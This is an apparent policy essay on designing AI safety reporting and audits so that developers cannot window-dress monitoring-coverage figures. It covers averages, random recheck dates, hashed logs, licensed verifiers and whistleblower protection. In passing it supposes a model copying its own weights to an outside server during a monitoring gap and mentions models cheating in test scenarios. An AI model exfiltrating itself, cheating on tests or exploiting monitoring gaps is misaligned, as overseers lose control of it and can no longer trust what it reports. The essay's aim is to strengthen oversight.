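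The August Risk Report was a different kind of near miss. Claude Mythos 5 reviewed it in 24 minutes and judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". The section relied on a mechanism for excluding certain data, which had repeatedly failed, and some of Anthropic's evaluations had leaked into its training data. A model trained on a test may do well on it without behaving as well elsewhere. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address this one in more detail. A company that wanted to deceive its readers would be unlikely to have published the review, but the section still made the situation look better than it was.

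The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that developers report honestly. Lehman used Repo 105 for about seven years before collapsing, and Volkswagen's software went undetected for about six. To notice window dressing, someone has to compare the reported figure with figures for other days. Munyan could do this because he had confidential daily records of actual transactions. In California, the public can't see the summaries and the state office doesn't receive the daily logs.

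## Design features that would make AI safety reports harder to manipulate

A company can improve a figure for one day much more easily than for a whole quarter, so most useful reforms base figures on more days or let outsiders examine days the company did not choose. No single reform prevents every method of manipulation. For example, a company that must report averages can still change a definition, and one that must keep its definitions fixed can still put a model into use the day after the coverage date.

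Many examples here use the invented developer that monitors 60% of its internal AI activity for the first 80 days of a 90-day quarter and 99% for the last 10.

### Averages, reported with the worst day

Averaging over every day of the quarter lowers that developer's figure from 99% to 64.3%. The banking evidence supports averaging, since dealers whose parent banks reported averages barely cut their borrowing at quarter-end.

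An average can hide a short, severe lapse. Suppose a developer monitors 99% of its models' activity on 89 days of a 90-day reporting period and none on the remaining day. Its average is 97.9%, which readers could mistake for steady coverage. If the models perform 1,000 tasks a day, steady coverage at that level would leave 21 tasks unmonitored each day. Instead, 10 tasks went unmonitored on each of the 89 days and all 1,000 on the other, which may be enough for a model to copy its own weights to an outside server.

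The report should therefore also give the lowest daily figure and the number of days below a fixed level, such as 95%. A harmless outage will sometimes make the lowest figure look alarming, but the company can explain that in a sentence.

Daily figures take little work to produce once software logs the activity and calculates the percentage. Daily reporting doesn't suit anything that takes people weeks to measure, such as a thorough test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

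A company could still game an average of daily coverage by doing more work on badly monitored days. If it runs 1,000 tasks a day at 99% coverage for 80 days and 5,000 a day at 60% for 10 days, the average of the daily percentages is 94.7%, but the company monitored only 84% of its tasks. The rule should therefore require companies to divide the total number of monitored tasks in the period by the total number of tasks.

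### Coverage dates drawn at random afterwards

A regulator could also wait until the quarter has ended, draw a few dates at random and ask for the figures for those days. The developer in the example has ten good days, so its chance of showing only good days falls quickly as the regulator draws more dates:

| Dates drawn | Calculation | Chance that all fall on good days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ÷ 90 | 11.1% |
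| 2 | 45 ÷ 4,005 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 120 ÷ 117,480 | 0.1% |

The last row is the number of ways to choose three of the ten good days (120) divided by the number of ways to choose any three of the 90 days (117,480). The most likely result, with a chance of about 70%, is three days at 60%. For a better than even chance of three good days, the developer would have to keep coverage at 99% for 72 days of the quarter.

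Checking random dates is unlikely to catch a rare lapse. If monitoring fails on a single day in a 90-day period, three random dates have only a 3.3% chance of including it. A regulator that can get figures for every day should ask for all of them and choose at random which ones to check.

Random selection is more useful for expensive tests. A developer could keep a copy of every model version it uses internally, and the regulator could pick a date at random and have testers examine the version in use that day. The developer could no longer choose a weaker version to test, but it would have to store and protect many copies.

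American air-monitoring agencies need to know their monitoring dates in advance because staff have to visit the sites. AI developers' logs can record every day, so a regulator could draw the dates afterwards. A developer might claim that the log for a day with unfavorable results is missing, so the rule should count a missing day as unmonitored. The regulator could take the dates from a public lottery result to avoid suspicion that someone fixed the draw.

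### Fixed definitions and restatement

A definition has to specify what counts as a task, what counts as monitoring and which models the figure covers. If a company changes any of these, it should recalculate its figures for earlier quarters and say whether the change makes the figure look better or worse. Accounting rules already require something similar. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly describe about two-thirds of the material changes to their safety frameworks, so AI developers are unlikely to do this unprompted.

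The drawback is that definitions go out of date. If models start working for weeks on a single job, counting "tasks" will stop making sense. Reporting the figure under both the old and new definitions for a year would let the company update it without breaking the series, provided it still has the data.

Restatement doesn't help if the company keeps the definition and changes its activity to fit it. Suppose it monitors 600 of 1,000 daily tasks, then splits each monitored task into two smaller ones. It now monitors 1,200 of 1,600 tasks, so coverage has risen from 60% to 75% even though it monitors no additional work. A second measure in a different unit, such as the share of computing time monitored, would expose this because it would hardly change.

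### Continuity from one report to the next

Each report should cover a period that starts the day after the last one ended, so that every day falls in exactly one report. It should list every model the developer used internally during that period, with the first and last dates of use. The developer would then have to disclose even a model it started using the day after one period ended and retired just before the end of the next.

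Counts should also carry over from one report to the next, just as the opening balance in a company's accounts has to match the previous year's closing balance. If a developer's last report ended with two open faults in its safeguards, and staff have since found seven more and fixed six, three should still be open. If the new report lists two, the developer should have to explain what happened to the third.

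This reform would probably take the least work, since it mostly involves copying figures from the previous report. A company could get around it by treating a new model as a minor version of an old one, or by merging two faults into one. Both tactics would leave traces that only someone with access to the company's internal records could see.

### Event triggers alongside the calendar

Periodic reports need event-triggered reports alongside them, so that companies don't wait until April to disclose a serious incident from January. The main weakness of event triggers is that companies often decide when the countdown to the reporting deadline begins.

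The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill in the House of Representatives to regulate frontier AI, has a better reporting trigger than California's undefined "discovering". As introduced in July, it would give a developer 72 hours to report from when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. In the earlier example of a model that copied its weights to an outside server, the clock would start at the latest when the engineers confirmed the incident, so waiting eight days for a committee would not postpone the deadline. The bill also covers unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody gets hurt.

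A regulator could add a reporting trigger that requires no judgment, such as monitoring coverage falling below 80% for a day. Some of the resulting reports would be false alarms, and the regulator would need staff to read them.

A company can still avoid learning the facts, so its quarterly report should include details of how hard it looked for them, such as how many transcripts it searched and which tools it used.

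### Logs that someone else can recheck

If a company can no longer gain much by improving its results on a few days, it might lie about the other days. To catch this, someone has to be able to recalculate the reported figure from the original logs.

Suppose the developer reports 99% for all 90 days, and 80 of those daily figures are false. An inspector picks three days at random and recalculates their figures. The developer escapes detection only if all three are among the ten honest days, which again has a 0.1% chance. The inspector is less likely to catch a developer that falsifies fewer figures. If only five of the 90 are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 16%.

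Whether this deters the company depends on the penalty as well. In the simplest model, lying doesn't pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains. For a gain of $2 million, the condition gives these figures:

| False days out of 90 | Days rechecked | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | 99.9% | $2.0 million |
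| 5 | 3 | 15.9% | $12.6 million |
| 5 | 10 | 45.3% | $4.4 million |

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter this company even if detection were certain, unless it also feared for its reputation. The July bill has the same maximum but counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so 90 days could cost up to $90 million. It is unclear whether daily counting would apply to a false quarterly summary, because the bill's rules on developers' false statements cover the reports they publish with new models, their registration statements and their responses to verifiers' assessments, but don't mention quarterly summaries. In practice *p* is also lower than in the table, since the government has to win its case as well as find the error.

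In this condition, the legal penalty for lawful window dressing is zero, so a regulator has to reduce *G* instead, which averages and random dates do.

None of this works unless companies keep their logs. The bill would make the largest developers keep outside assessors' reports and the supporting material for five years, but that might not include logs for days that no assessor examined. To keep a company from editing old logs unnoticed, the rule could require it to send the regulator a "hash" of each day's file, a short code calculated from the file that reveals almost nothing about its contents. Any later change to the file would produce a different code.

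A hash can't show whether the log was complete when it was hashed. The easiest way to evade a recheck is to leave some activity out of the log. An auditor can look for omissions by comparing the logs with the company's total computing use. If the logged tasks account for only 80% of the processor time, some activity wasn't logged.

Logs also contain customers' conversations and research secrets, so keeping them for years creates a risk of its own.

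### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Someone independent needs to do the rechecking. The House of Representatives bill would create a new office in the Commerce Department to license "independent verification organizations". Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one of these organizations.

Several details would make the process hard to game:

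- The verifier decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, so the developer doesn't control the date.
- The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and has to state the period it covers and any limits on its access.
- The government can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding.
- If the verifier determines that something the developer told the government in response to an earlier assessment is no longer accurate, it has seven days to report this.

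The last rule applies to window dressing. If the developer told the government that it monitored 99% of its activity and then let coverage fall back to 60% on 1 April, the verifier would have to report the change within a week of confirming it.

But the verifier's main job is to judge whether a developer's safeguards make the benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk. That question is broad, and the bill doesn't specifically require the verifier to check whether a reported figure is typical of the quarter. The Commerce Department could add that check when it sets minimum requirements for assessments.

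Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable. The argument about methods is convincing, but a developer choosing between verifiers may prefer the one that asks fewer questions, and the government might revoke a lenient verifier's licence only after something has gone wrong.

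According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, states would have licensed the verifiers under an earlier draft of the bill. A single federal licensing office seems better, because verifiers could otherwise apply in whichever state had the weakest requirements.

The bill is a long way from becoming law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office explains that the July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan has since rewritten that part. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that stricter state laws would survive under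 a summary she released on 19 November. The full text was not yet out when the article appeared ten days later.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and that Obernolte has not formally joined it. The verification details above come from the July text and could change. Two rival bills are also before Congress. The MONITOR Act would also use independent verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

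### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the organisation as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

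The audit level affects whether an auditor can detect window dressing. An auditor who received only the log for 31 March would correctly confirm that the developer monitored 99% of its activity that day. With access to the rest of the quarter's logs, which seems achievable at level 2, the auditor would see the jump on 22 March. If the developer had also forged the logs, even a level 2 audit might not be enough.

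The paper also has a good solution for reports that are accurate on their date and wrong a week later. It proposes that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, an auditor could write that an opinion holds only while monitoring coverage stays above 95%. If the developer let coverage fall below that on 1 April, the opinion would lapse that day.

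Voluntary audits may arrive before compulsory ones. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator to assess each company's safety controls and for an independent board committee to receive the findings. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year.

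The accord gives little basis for trust so far. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies don't have to publish the results, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can presumably choose its auditor and negotiate what the auditor looks at. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government won't simply wait for companies to say they have done the work, but he did not explain how it would check.

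### A named executive's signature

An executive who has to sign a report has a personal reason to ask where its figures came from. But after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required executives to sign company accounts, companies more often manipulated their real activity to improve their reported figures. A signature that covers only the accuracy of the figures would therefore not address the main problem in AI reporting.

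A better statement would also cover the company's operations: "We made no temporary change to our monitoring or workload that improved this figure, except as described below." Signing this would not disadvantage an honest company, but a company that raised its monitoring coverage for ten days would have to disclose the change or make a false statement.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires the verifier's lead partner to certify that each assessment is accurate and omits nothing material. It doesn't require an executive to certify the developer's own reports in the same way, though this seems easy to add.

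Certification has drawbacks. Executives will want their staff to certify the information to them first, and lawyers will push for vaguer figures that nobody can prove wrong. An executive can also avoid trouble by not asking about problems. The statement should therefore name the people the executive consulted, including whoever runs the monitoring system.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Staff know whether a good week was typical, and they can report one that wasn't without waiting for an audit. Existing laws may not protect someone who reveals that a company lawfully changed its practices for a short time to look safer in a report. An operational certificate, signed by the company and given to a regulator, would help. If the certificate were false, an engineer who exposed the temporary change would be reporting a breach of the law.

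Federal protection for AI whistleblowers is still a proposal. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a bill that would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability, a breach of federal AI law or a failure to respond properly to a danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

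The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, included a part on whistleblowers, but the July bill dropped it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the new bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly too strong, since the bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially. But temporarily improved monitoring isn't such an incident, and a reporting channel doesn't stop a company from firing the person who uses it.

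Some whistleblower reports will be mistaken or malicious, and a few may reveal secrets. A company can also make whistleblowing harder by splitting the work so that few people see both the daily logs and the final report. Giving the monitoring team a copy of the published figure would solve most of that problem.

### Measurement on outsiders' schedules

Outside testers who choose their own test dates don't depend on the company's honesty. For example, a testing firm could buy ordinary access to every developer's public models. On an unannounced day each month, it could run them all through the same scenarios and count how often the models cheat.

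A developer with one model that cheated in 5% of runs and another that cheated in 40% could no longer publish only the 5% result. The firm would also apply the same definition of cheating to every developer, so readers could compare their results.

Developers could respond by training on similar scenarios, which might improve the score more than the behaviour. They could also treat a known tester's account differently, much as Volkswagen's cars ran differently in laboratory tests. Testers can make both harder by changing the scenarios and using ordinary accounts, though results are then somewhat harder to compare over time.

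More importantly, such a firm can test only models that outsiders can use, so it can't measure an unreleased model or the share of internal activity that a company monitors. Measuring those requires an outsider working inside the company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would embed external evaluators with "employee-like access". An evaluator who is there every day sees ordinary weeks as well as reporting weeks, but may also grow friendly with the people they are assessing, so evaluators should probably rotate.

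The SAFE AI Act would use government staff for this, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Objections

Cost is a weaker objection for AI developers than for most companies, because the rules would apply mainly to very large firms and software can produce most of the figures every day. Outside auditors and embedded evaluators are the expensive part. Smaller developers could reasonably face lighter requirements, as they do under the FRONTIER Act, which requires licensed verifiers only for the largest developers.

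Trade secrets are a bigger concern for logs than for published figures, because a competitor learns very little from a monitoring percentage or a coverage date. Auditors need to see sensitive material, but as Brundage and colleagues observe, companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The House of Representatives bill lets developers redact the public version of a verifier's report and the government review any redaction that looks too broad.

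Security is a better reason for caution, because a report that coverage is low at weekends would help someone planning to steal a model. The company could give exact dates to the regulator and publish only the averages, the lowest value and the number of bad days. Security rules can also hinder an audit. Developers could forbid auditors from taking notes or copying anything during the separate yearly compliance audit that the bill requires, and auditors without notes will struggle to notice that a definition has changed since the previous year.

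Companies paying their own auditors is a serious problem. The bill forbids the yearly auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and forbids any payment that depends on the result. But even an auditor on a flat fee has a reason to be agreeable if the company can hire someone else next year. The bill also has the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry, which is useful but happens after the audits.

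Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The regulator could instead charge every developer a fee, then assign and pay the auditors itself. The bill would already charge developers a fee to run its registration system, so a system for collecting fees would exist. The main disadvantage is that the regulator might choose badly in a field with few qualified auditors.

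Finally, reporting can crowd out safety work. Anthropic's experience with its three-month testing limit suggests this is a real danger when each report requires difficult tests. The best answer is to separate frequent reporting from difficult tests. Software can calculate monitoring coverage every day with almost no work from researchers, while thorough tests of dangerous abilities can happen once or twice a year and after major changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division, with automated monitoring for what changes quickly and occasional deep reviews for areas such as governance and safety culture.

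If a company reports only monitoring coverage, that work may also crowd out safety work it doesn't report, so the regulator should change some of the figures it checks from year to year.

### A sample specification

A regulator that wanted one quarterly figure on internal monitoring could define it as follows. The thresholds and deadlines are only illustrative.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Figure | monitored tasks divided by all tasks that AI models perform inside the company |
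| Monitored | a person or an automated monitor reviewed the full record of the task within 24 hours |
| All tasks | includes tests, training runs and short automated jobs; missing records count as unmonitored |
| Period | every day of the quarter, starting the day after the last report ended |
| Results | average, lowest day, days below 95%, last ten days of the quarter, first ten days of the next |
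| Second unit | the same average by computing time |
| Changed definition | restate the last four quarters and report both versions for a year |
| Event trigger | tell the regulator within 72 hours of any day below 80% |
| Records | keep daily logs for five years and send the regulator a hash of each one |
| Recheck | after the quarter, the regulator draws three dates and an auditor it has assigned recalculates them |
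| Signature | a named executive certifies the figures and discloses any temporary change that improved them |
| Deadline | 30 days after the quarter ends |

The invented developer's report for the first quarter of 2027 would then look like this:

| Result | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Average for the quarter | 64.3% |
| Lowest day | 60% |
| Days below 95% | 80 of 90 |
| 22 to 31 March | 99% |
| 1 to 10 April | 60% |
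| Rechecked dates (14 January, 20 February, 9 March) | 60% on each |

Any reader can see what happened at the end of March. The regulator would have known about the low coverage since the first week of January, because of the 80% trigger.

The figure still doesn't measure how well the monitor detects misbehaviour. A developer could reach 99% with a cheap model that reads every record but never flags one. The auditor could test the monitor by inserting records of known misbehaviour into the stream, on dates the developer doesn't know, and publishing the share it catches.
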